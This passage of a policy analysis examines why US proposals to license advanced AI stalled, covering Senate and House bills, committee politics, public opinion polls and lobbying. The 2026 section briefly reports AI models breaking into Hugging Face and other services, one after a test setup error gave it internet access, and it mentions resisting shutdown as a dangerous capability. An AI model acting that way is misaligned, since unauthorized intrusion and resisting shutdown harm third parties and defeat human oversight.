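The group's way of choosing topics made this outcome likely. *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Senate AI Working Group's roadmap, describes its contents as "areas of consensus that we believe merit bipartisan consideration". Senators did not agree on a new federal regulator in 2024, and even those who wanted one disagreed about what it should regulate. There was consensus on research funding, and the roadmap's most definite request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defense, a figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

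One recommendation came fairly close to licensing. After a year of meetings, the group asked committees to work out under what circumstances the law should require a model to be evaluated before deployment, but did not choose an answer itself. Altman had proposed a capability threshold in May 2023, and Romney and Reed had proposed a threshold of 10^26 operations in April 2024.

The roadmap also came out two days before the deadline for public comments on the framework from Romney and his colleagues, so it could not have reflected all of the comments.

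The reactions to the roadmap that Miller and Hendrix collected were mostly negative, though some companies approved. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, commended it, which is consistent with Montgomery's testimony that existing regulators should handle AI. Akin Gump's *Senate AI Working Group Releases Long-Anticipated Roadmap for AI Policy* explains that the committees of jurisdiction were meant to use the recommendations in drafting bills on particular sectors. Less than eight months of that Congress remained, and they included an election. The law firm Mintz wrote the next day, in *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda* (2024), that comprehensive AI legislation was unlikely before that Congress ended.

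### The Thune–Klobuchar bill

The Commerce Committee already had a general AI bill to work on. Thune and Klobuchar had introduced S. 3312 with four other senators on November 15, 2023, according to the Congressional Record (2023). Two more joined later, for a total of four Republicans and four Democrats. On July 31, 2024, the committee approved a substitute that replaced the bill's whole text, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023).

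The bill would regulate AI by use. As the committee approved it, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024) puts the stricter duties on two kinds of system:

- A **high-impact** system makes decisions about a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, health care, government services or insurance, or largely replaces the human who would make them.
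- A **critical-impact** system does the same for biometric identification without consent, the running of critical infrastructure such as power and water, or criminal justice.

In both cases the system must also pose a significant risk to safety or violate people's legal rights. The duties fall mainly on the deployer, the organization that uses the system, but the company that built the underlying model must tell the deployer about the model's training data, abilities and limits.

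A deployer of a high-impact system would send the Commerce Department a report on it before deployment and every year afterward. For a critical-impact system, the process would run as follows:

1. The deployer assesses the system's risks at least 30 days before releasing it or putting it to use.
2. It sends the commerce secretary a report within 90 days of finishing the assessment.
3. The secretary may ask for more information.
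4. The secretary "may not prohibit" the deployer from making the system available to the public on the basis of that review.

Under the two deadlines, a deployer that finished its assessment exactly 30 days before release would not have to report until 60 days after release, so the government might not learn of a danger until two months after the public was exposed to it.

According to MeriTalk, the bill as Thune and Klobuchar introduced it would also have providers of critical-impact AI certify their own compliance with Commerce Department standards. The department would first have to go through a five-step process that includes setting up an advisory committee and sending Congress a five-year plan for testing and certification. Carmakers certify their cars in much the same way, but the government had decades of crash data when it wrote the car standards.

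The committee's substitute is broader than the original in some places and narrower in others. In the original, a risk was "significant" only if it was severe, intense, probable and long-lasting. The committee changed this so that one kind of serious harm was enough. The original would also have required nearly every public website or app, except small ones, to tell users when it used generative AI. The substitute limits this duty to platforms that are mainly forums for users' own posts, so it would probably not apply to ChatGPT.

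The new wording on rights is a worse problem. The original covered systems that posed a significant risk to constitutional rights, while the substitute covers systems that violate rights. Since a program for ranking job applicants rarely endangers anyone's safety, an employer would have to report on one only after concluding that its own software violated the law, which few employers would do voluntarily.

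Sectoral agencies would do much of the remaining work. NIST would write guidelines within a year, and within two years 14 named departments would each produce a plan for overseeing high-impact AI in their fields. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles hiring discrimination, is not on the list, though the secretary could add it.

Of the four test cases, the bill would do most about the hiring tool in Case B, if the employer admitted that the tool was high-impact. It would cover a GPT-4-class model (Case A) only when someone used it for a listed purpose. It would do almost nothing about a model that helps make a biological weapon (Case C) or breaks into other computers (Case D), because neither is a listed use. The bill would direct NIST to support methods for detecting and reducing "anomalous behavior" in AI systems. This might produce better tests for Case D, but companies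 would have no duty to run them.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about extreme risks from AI, asked for two changes that would have brought the bill much closer to a licensing system. It wanted advanced general-purpose models to count as critical-impact and the secretary to be able to keep a system off the market if the reported risk was unacceptable, but the committee made neither change.

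Even this bill never reached a vote in the full Senate. It gave the government no power to refuse anything, and its eight sponsors were divided equally between the parties and included the incoming majority leader. Maria Cantwell of Washington, who chaired the committee, formally reported it on December 18, 2024, four and a half months after the markup. Romney introduced his bill the next day, and both bills lapsed on January 3, 2025. Licensing may have been unpopular in the Senate, but that Congress did not pass this milder bill either.

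### The House task force

The Republican-controlled House set up a task force on AI in February 2024, with twelve members from each party. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, both of California, led it. Its report came out on December 17, 2024, two days before the Romney–Reed bill. The members recommended keeping the sectoral structure, in which each agency regulates AI within its own field, and proceeding incrementally as the technology developed.

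The report's approach leaves little room for a central licensing body, at least as an early step. The Senate proposals already had almost no chance of passing when the report came out, but it is good evidence of how the House would have received one. A bill that got 60 votes in the Senate would have gone to a chamber whose own specialists, in both parties, had just recommended a different approach.

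### The leaders' choice of route

Schumer's process is the best-documented reason the proposals got no help from Senate leadership. Three groups of sponsors asked him or his working group for a regulator, in September 2023, January 2024 and April 2024, but the group's roadmap did not recommend one.

Schumer's choice of route explains less than it seems to, because he controlled the floor but committee chairs controlled the markups. Cantwell could have taken up the Bennet–Welch bill at any time in 2023 or 2024, and Durbin, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, could have taken up the Warren–Graham bill. Schumer may also have left licensing out because he had already concluded that it could not get 60 votes, in which case his choice was a result of the opposition rather than a separate cause.

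### Competing committees

The proposals were scattered across committees. Two bills went to Commerce and one to Judiciary, while the Blumenthal–Hawley framework came out of a Judiciary subcommittee but might well have gone to Commerce as a bill. Committee membership seems to have mattered too. All eight sponsors of the Thune–Klobuchar bill sat on the Commerce Committee, while the Bennet–Welch bill had one sponsor there, Welch, and the Romney–Reed bill had one, Moran. Committee members can press their chair for a markup every week, which is much harder for other senators.

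The Warren–Graham bill did not get a markup, even though Graham was the senior Republican on the committee that received it. He may have been unable to get one, or he may not have tried very hard.

None of this shows committees fighting over a licensing bill. The clearest evidence that jurisdiction slows AI legislation comes from the House in 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote a 269-page draft that would have gone to as many as eight committees. They split it into 11 bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject. The House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor. The problem is probably milder in the Senate, which normally refers a bill to one committee according to its main subject. It would be worst for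 a bill creating a regulator with a wide remit, because more committee chairs would have a claim to a bill covering privacy, elections, hiring and weapons.

### Republican opposition

Only four Republicans (Hawley, Graham, Romney and Moran) put their names to any of the five proposals, and they did not all support the same one. A bill would have needed nine Republican votes even if every Democrat had supported it. Cruz, who blocked Hawley's short Section 230 bill, was the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, where two of the three regulator bills were pending.

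No Republican voted against a licensing bill in 2023 or 2024, because none came to a vote. Democrats had majorities on the committees and could have approved the bills without Republican help, as majorities often do to make a point. They did not, and Warren's bill attracted no Democratic cosponsor. Republican opposition can explain the committee chairs' lack of interest only indirectly, if the chairs saw no point in marking up a bill that would fail on the floor. Lobbying could also have influenced them.

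Republicans supported some AI legislation. Cruz and Klobuchar wrote the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and Trump signed it in May 2025. The act addresses a specific harm and leaves enforcement against platforms to an existing agency, the FTC. This suggests that Republicans objected more to a new agency with power over product releases than to regulation itself.

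### Late and missing texts

The Senate never had a realistic chance to pass two of the proposals. Blumenthal and Hawley never turned their framework into a bill, and the Romney–Reed bill had only fifteen days, including Christmas, before the Congress ended.

It's less certain that an earlier Romney–Reed bill would have done better. The Thune–Klobuchar bill took 259 days from introduction to markup. At that speed, a bill introduced with the Romney–Reed framework on April 16 would have reached markup on December 31, three days before the Congress ended. The Future of AI Innovation Act took only 104 days, but its lead sponsor was Cantwell, the committee's chair. The four senators would have needed either a finished bill in 2023 or a sponsor like her.

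The two platform bills were complete texts six months and almost four months before the Thune–Klobuchar bill was ready. Their sponsors used that time to write letters to Schumer. They had as much time as the legislative process normally allows, so lateness does not explain the bills' failure to advance.

### Competition with China

There is little direct evidence for this explanation. The Romney–Reed bill would have had Congress declare that the government should address extreme risks while ensuring that American companies can "maintain an advantage over foreign adversaries." The roadmap also called for stronger protection against adversaries acquiring sensitive technology. So senators were thinking about China in 2024, but Altman and Welch had already discussed China in May 2023, when enthusiasm for a license was highest.

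The sponsors of the Romney–Reed bill also used competition to argue for it. The bill would have let an official prohibit a model's release, and its title referred to American dominance. The sponsors probably would not have chosen that title to attract support if fear of China had already made such a power unacceptable.

The explanation fits the following years better. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, seventeen days after the 118th Congress ended, and that May Altman and Cruz both argued against licensing by appealing to American leadership. R1's release can help explain why nobody revived the Romney–Reed bill, but it came too late to explain why nobody marked up the other proposals in 2023.

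### After the break-ins of 2026

The break-ins of the summer of 2026 gave supporters of a regulator the concrete example they had lacked. In 2023, Russell could only describe a hypothetical system that broke into other computers and say it should be forbidden. In September 2026, MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* listed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that had done so. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and four other publicly available services, and a Meta model had hacked another company after a mistake in a test's setup gave it internet access.

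Some of the year's bills are a response to these events, and others were already in progress. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, cited the Hugging Face attack when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Their bill would ask NIST for ways to discover and control AI agents. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, based on a draft they had published on June 4, before the attack. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security who could license the independent organizations that assess AI companies. The companies would not need a license, but the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict their work if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk." Obernolte told a conference in September that he hoped for a hearing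 in November.

Opposition in the Senate continued after the incidents. On September 16, John Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill requiring a "kill switch" in every advanced model sold in the United States. The company, not the government, would decide when to use it. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the rule was so open-ended that it might apply to search engines and software that checks prescriptions (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy rejected this as another delay. Two weeks later, a Republican objection also stopped an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, who promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026).

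It is unclear from these objections how many Republicans shared them, and Kennedy is a Republican too. Still, his bill would have required much less than a license, and it failed at a time when the heads of several leading AI companies were asking for a slower pace. WLRN also lists Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune, by then majority leader, as working on a revived AI safety bill. But bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled by September 29, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

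Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went much further. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and introduced it on September 23. As Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* and Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describe it, the bill would work in stages:

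1. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that exceeds human performance in most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.
2. It would pause the development of other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.
3. After the pause, developers would need the department's approval before deploying an advanced system.
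4. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as making unauthorized cyberattacks or resisting shutdown.

The third stage is a license in the full sense. The fourth stage would cover Case D while the model was still in the laboratory, which the Romney–Reed veto would not have done. Individuals who broke the rules could get up to 20 years in prison, and a company could be dissolved, a penalty similar to the one in the Warren–Graham bill. The new department resembles the cabinet-level organization Marcus suggested in 2023.

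The definition is the difficult part, because a department would have to decide what counts as "most domains" and how to measure human performance in each, and a company that got the answer wrong could cease to exist. The Los Angeles Times says the bill is unlikely to pass in a Congress that has failed to agree on much weaker rules. Several current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but it had no Republican sponsor when it was introduced.

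Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has concentrated instead on monitoring inside AI companies. The leading companies had begun promising to let independent evaluators work inside them. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called this one of the most promising suggestions and wanted the law to require it of every company. A monitor inside the company could notice a break-in during training, which an examiner who sees only the finished model would miss. Whether this amounts to a license depends on who decides what to do after the monitor reports a danger. If the company still decides, Schiff's proposal is closer to OpenAI's plan than to Altman's original one.

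On October 8, Schiff argued that competition makes voluntary promises hard to keep, because a careful company risks falling behind. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* contrasts his position with that of Trump, who had just persuaded the largest companies to sign a voluntary AI safety agreement that he called "morally binding." Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Trump had told the United Nations in September that his administration would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in."

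Casar and Sanders want their bill to be a top priority for Democrats if the party wins both chambers in the November 2026 elections. Winning the Senate would let Democrats choose the committee chairs, but that would not guarantee a markup. The Democratic chairs of 2023 and 2024 did not hold one on any of the three regulator bills. A licensing bill would also need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and Trump could veto it.

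## Opinion polls and lobbying records

Nearly every survey from 2023 and 2024 found that more people supported federal AI regulation than opposed it, and most found majorities for an agency, a license or compulsory tests. Public opposition therefore does not explain why the proposals failed. But the size of the majorities depended heavily on how pollsters asked the question, and none of the surveys described here named any of the five proposals.

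### An agency for AI

The earliest of these polls, conducted in January 2023, predates the Senate hearings. Monmouth University Polling Institute (2023) funded the poll itself and surveyed 805 adults by telephone. Interviewers asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI "similar to how the FDA regulates" drugs and medical devices. Fifty-five percent favored the agency and 41 percent opposed it. Support was 70 percent among Democrats and 36 percent among Republicans.

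The polling firm SSRS asked 1,006 adults almost the same question in September 2023, without the comparison to the FDA. The poll's sponsor, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, reported 62 percent in favor of an agency and 38 percent against in *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023). This time 54 percent of Republicans were in favor.

In July, YouGov asked 1,001 voters about an agency in a survey for the AI Policy Institute, a new think tank that favors regulation. According to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*, 56 percent supported an agency, 14 percent opposed it and 30 percent were unsure.

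Opposition was 38 percent in the SSRS poll and 14 percent in the AIPI poll, though their questions were very similar. The most likely reason is that SSRS offered only "support" and "oppose," while 30 percent of AIPI's respondents were "unsure." If both groups held the same views, making AIPI's unsure respondents choose would have added 6 points to support and 24 to opposition. This is only a rough inference, since the polls were two months apart and one covered voters while the other covered all adults. Still, 14 percent probably understates the opposition a real bill would have met once people had to take sides.

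The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation used a different method, which it calls a policymaking simulation. *Artificial Intelligence* (Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus, 2024) reports that 3,610 registered voters read a briefing and rated arguments for and against each proposal before saying whether they supported it. Experts on both sides had reviewed the text. The agency in the survey would monitor AI, define best practices, advise Congress and enforce rules the government had adopted. Majorities found the arguments against it convincing, but 74 percent ended up in favor, including 68 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats. In the most Republican congressional districts, 71 percent were in favor.

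Kull and colleagues asked respondents about an agency devoted to AI. They present this as Senator Bennet's proposal, but it matches only loosely, because he proposed a regulator of digital platforms.

### A license or a test before release

AI Policy Institute's *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes, international standards* reports that in the institute's July 2023 poll, 64 percent of voters supported, and 13 percent opposed, a policy with three parts: a license for any organization producing advanced models, a safety evaluation of every such model, and audits by independent experts. Voters who wanted audits but no license had to accept or reject the whole policy. Ipsos, a commercial polling company, found 74 percent in favor of "requiring AI developers to obtain licenses or certification" in 2023, according to Voice of the People's *Current Polling on the Government’s Role in Regulating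 AI*. That question included certification, which can mean much less than a license. Neither poll therefore measured support for licensing alone.

The Maryland survey has the clearest question about permission. Under the proposal it described, a new program would have to pass a test run by the government or a verified third party, and if it failed, "it will not be approved for general use." Eighty-one percent of respondents supported this, though majorities had found four of the five opposing arguments convincing. But the question covered programs that decide on loans, jobs, benefits and medical coverage, like the hiring tool in Case B, so the result is much weaker evidence of support for licensing frontier models.

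A June 2024 poll of 1,481 voters by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), shortly after Schumer's group published its roadmap in May, came closer to the Romney–Reed idea. One option would have let a company release a new model only after a government board certified that the company had dealt with extreme risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* reports 80 percent for this option and 24 percent for self-regulation. AIPI says the question forced voters to choose, but the figures add up to 104 percent, so they can't be shares of a single choice. This makes the 80 percent hard to compare with the other results.

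| Survey | Proposal | For | Against | Republicans for | Democrats for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University Polling Institute, January 2023 | Agency like the FDA | 55% | 41% | 36% | 70% |
| The Hill on AIPI's poll, July 2023 | Agency | 56% | 14% | – | – |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | License, evaluation and audit together | 64% | 13% | – | – |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | Proof of safety before release | 65% | 11% | – | – |
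| Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, September 2023 | Agency | 62% | 38% | 54% | 76% |
| Kull and colleagues, February 2024 | Agency | 74% | – | 68% | 81% |
| Kull and colleagues, February 2024 | Government test for AI that makes important decisions | 81% | – | 76% | 88% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Certification by a government board | 80% | – | 76% | 84% |

### Wording and sponsors

In the summer of 2023, Ipsos got nearly opposite answers to related questions about who should oversee AI. Ipsos' *What the Future* (2023) reported a June poll that asked 1,120 adults whether they most wanted a world in which the companies building AI monitor it or one in which government does. Fifty-seven percent chose the companies and 43 percent chose government. A month later, after seven companies made commitments to the White House, Ipsos' *Most Americans want tech companies to commit to AI safeguards*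 (2023) reported that 71 percent wanted Congress to turn those commitments into law. Yet Ipsos' *Few Americans trust the companies developing AI systems to do so responsibly* (2023) found that most people did not trust the federal government to regulate AI.

These answers may be consistent. Steven Kull, director of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, concluded from a follow-up survey in 2025 that the public is wary of government regulation but more wary of AI without constraints. Respondents express more of the first concern when a question mentions "government" and more of the second when it mentions dangerous AI.

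When SSRS asked in the Vanderbilt poll about creating a team of AI experts inside the government, 77 percent were in favor. Support was 62 percent after SSRS presented the objection that government was already too big and could hire contractors, along with a reply about the contractors' fees and interests. It was 4 points lower among Democrats, at 82 percent, and 21 points lower among Republicans, at 44 percent. A Republican senator could reasonably expect a similar drop in support for an agency after a few weeks of advertising against it.

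In the Maryland survey, Republicans mostly stayed in favor after reading opposing arguments, which is evidence against a collapse in their support. But the survey was balanced and had just explained the harms of AI, and nobody they trusted was telling them how to vote.

Most of the poll sponsors had a policy agenda. AIPI says it wants to "pressure lawmakers to take action," and it chose which policies to ask about. Tech Oversight, the advocacy group that published *By 2-to-1 margin, voters nationwide want Congress to regulate AI* (2023), campaigns against the large technology companies. But its poll found a third of voters undecided, and only 42 percent of Democrats and 43 percent of Republicans in favor of congressional action. Companies also commission polls. In 2026 Anthropic sponsored a survey in Massachusetts that found 75 percent support for a state AI bill, according to GBH's *Most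 Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026).

A poll can be accurate even when its sponsor has a policy goal. AIPI used YouGov, an established firm, for its July poll and found 56 percent support for an agency, close to Monmouth's 55 percent. A sponsor has more influence over which alternatives respondents are offered, and AIPI later tested the effect of that choice itself. In June 2026, it asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight in eight ways. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that support ranged from 59 percent, for national-security testing of the most capable models, to 78 percent, for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation at all. All eight versions had majority support, but the 78 percent partly reflects the unpopularity of no regulation, which only 8 percent of voters wanted.

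### Popular ideas and Senate votes

Supporting an agency in a poll is easier than voting for one in the Senate. A senator has to vote on a particular text, with a budget, penalties and organized opponents, and will consider whether any constituents would change their vote over it. In 2023 few would have. AIPI acknowledged that AI was "currently less salient as a political issue than other topics." A company that could lose the right to release a product, however, cares a great deal about the outcome.

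Strong public support in a poll can have little effect on whether a bill passes. In AIPI's June 2026 survey, 86 percent of voters, including 83 percent of Republicans, wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Three months later, Rand Paul stopped Kennedy's "kill switch" bill by objecting to its wording, which no pollster had asked about.

### The polls of 2026

An AP-NORC Center poll from September 24 to 28, 2026, provides better evidence of public unease about AI than most earlier polling. It surveyed 2,140 adults from a panel recruited by random sampling. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent held that view, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

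These results concern speed and goals, and a person can want human control without wanting a license. People also disagree about who should control AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, had reported for Fox News in December 2025 that eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach but there was little agreement on who should regulate. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that people wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and thought companies and government should do this together.

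Republicans may have become more favorable to a regulator since 2023, but it's unclear how much of the difference between two polls reflects a change of mind. In 2023, 36 percent of Republicans told Monmouth they wanted an agency like the FDA. In AIPI's 2026 poll, 66 percent supported a formal review of models before release, which is not the same as supporting an agency. The polls also sampled people differently. Monmouth telephoned a random sample, while AIPI used volunteers from online panels.

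The midterm elections in November 2026 were the first in which AI clearly mattered to many voters. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had strongly influenced their choice. Because this result combines AI with data centers, it seems too weak to support the roundup's claim that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities opposed building data centers in their own communities, but a vote against a local data center does not show support for federal AI licensing.

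Democrats won both chambers, but with 56 Senate seats they would still need four Republican votes for a bill to reach 60. In December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) listed the leading ideas in Congress as safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reports and transparency, but found no clear consensus on which could become law.

### Counting lobbyists

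Lobbying on AI grew fast while the senators were writing their proposals. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles federal lobbying reports, counted 158 organizations lobbying on AI in 2022, about 450 in 2023 and about 650 in 2024. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counted individual lobbyists and found more than 3,400 working on AI in 2023, up 120 percent from 2022.

The numbers measure attention better than they measure opposition. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, lobbyists file a report every quarter that names the client, the lobbyists, the subjects and any specific bills, and the chambers or agencies they contacted. It also gives a total for income or spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000. The law does not require them to disclose:

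- whether the client supported or opposed a bill;
- which senators or staff members they met;
- how much of the money went to each subject.

OpenSecrets counts every organization that mentions AI in its lobbying reports, so a hospital chain that mentions it once counts the same as a company that lobbies against a license all year. The organizations counted in 2023 spent more than $950 million on federal lobbying that year, but that sum covers every subject they lobbied on. OpenAI's reported spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and the filings don't show whether any of it went toward lobbying for the license Altman had proposed.

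The filings also leave out a lot of influence. People who lobby for less than a fifth of the time they work for a client generally don't have to register, and the act doesn't cover advertising, research grants or opinion polls.

### Who favored a license, and who paid

Companies' public positions are more informative than the counts. Among companies that did not testify, Google told the Commerce Department in June 2023 that it would rather have a central body such as NIST advise existing regulators than create a "Department of AI." BSA, a trade group for business software companies, campaigned for companies to assess the impact of their own high-risk systems, which is close to what the Thune–Klobuchar bill would have required. Marc Andreessen of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued, also in June 2023, that AI executives calling for regulation stood to profit from a government-protected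 cartel. His firm invests in startups, which had an interest in avoiding such rules.

The Center for AI Policy wanted stricter regulation than any senator had proposed in a bill. In April 2024 it published a model law that would require developers of the most dangerous systems to get a permit from a new federal agency.

Licensing had wealthy backers too. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told Politico that these fellows might push for licensing and so help the leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the foundation. In February 2024, Politico reported that the Center for AI Policy and another AI safety group had recently begun lobbying with money from technology billionaires.

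This reporting shows that supporters of licensing had access to the Senate. It doesn't show that the fellows wrote any of the five proposals, or that the senators would have held different views without them. A donor may also simply believe that AI is dangerous. The reporting does suggest that both sides had financial backing, although the safety groups were tiny compared with a company like Meta, which spent about $19 million on federal lobbying in 2023.

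Both sides have raised more money since the bills of 2023 and 2024. Andreessen Horowitz and other investors launched a political fund in August 2025 with over $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. AP reports that a group called Irreplaceable started a seven-figure campaign in December 2026 to halt all frontier AI development.

### Whether lobbying stopped a proposal

None of this evidence shows that lobbying stopped a particular proposal. The most suggestive account is an April 2024 Time magazine report that AI companies were less supportive of regulation in private meetings with congressional offices than in public, and tended to ask for voluntary or very permissive rules. This lobbying may well have discouraged committee chairs, but the report concerns mandatory rules in general rather than a licensing agency specifically.

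Lobbying filings can show which clients listed the Warren–Graham bill, but not whether they supported or opposed it. The two frameworks had no bill numbers to search for, and the last quarterly reports of 2024 cover only about the first twelve days after Romney's bill was introduced.

Lobbying is much better documented for a California bill of the same period, SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of very large models. OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz publicly opposed the bill. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Even this record doesn't show that the companies' opposition caused the veto, because Newsom gave his own reasons, including that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of how people used them. In the Senate, no licensing bill got far enough for companies to have to oppose it in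 public.
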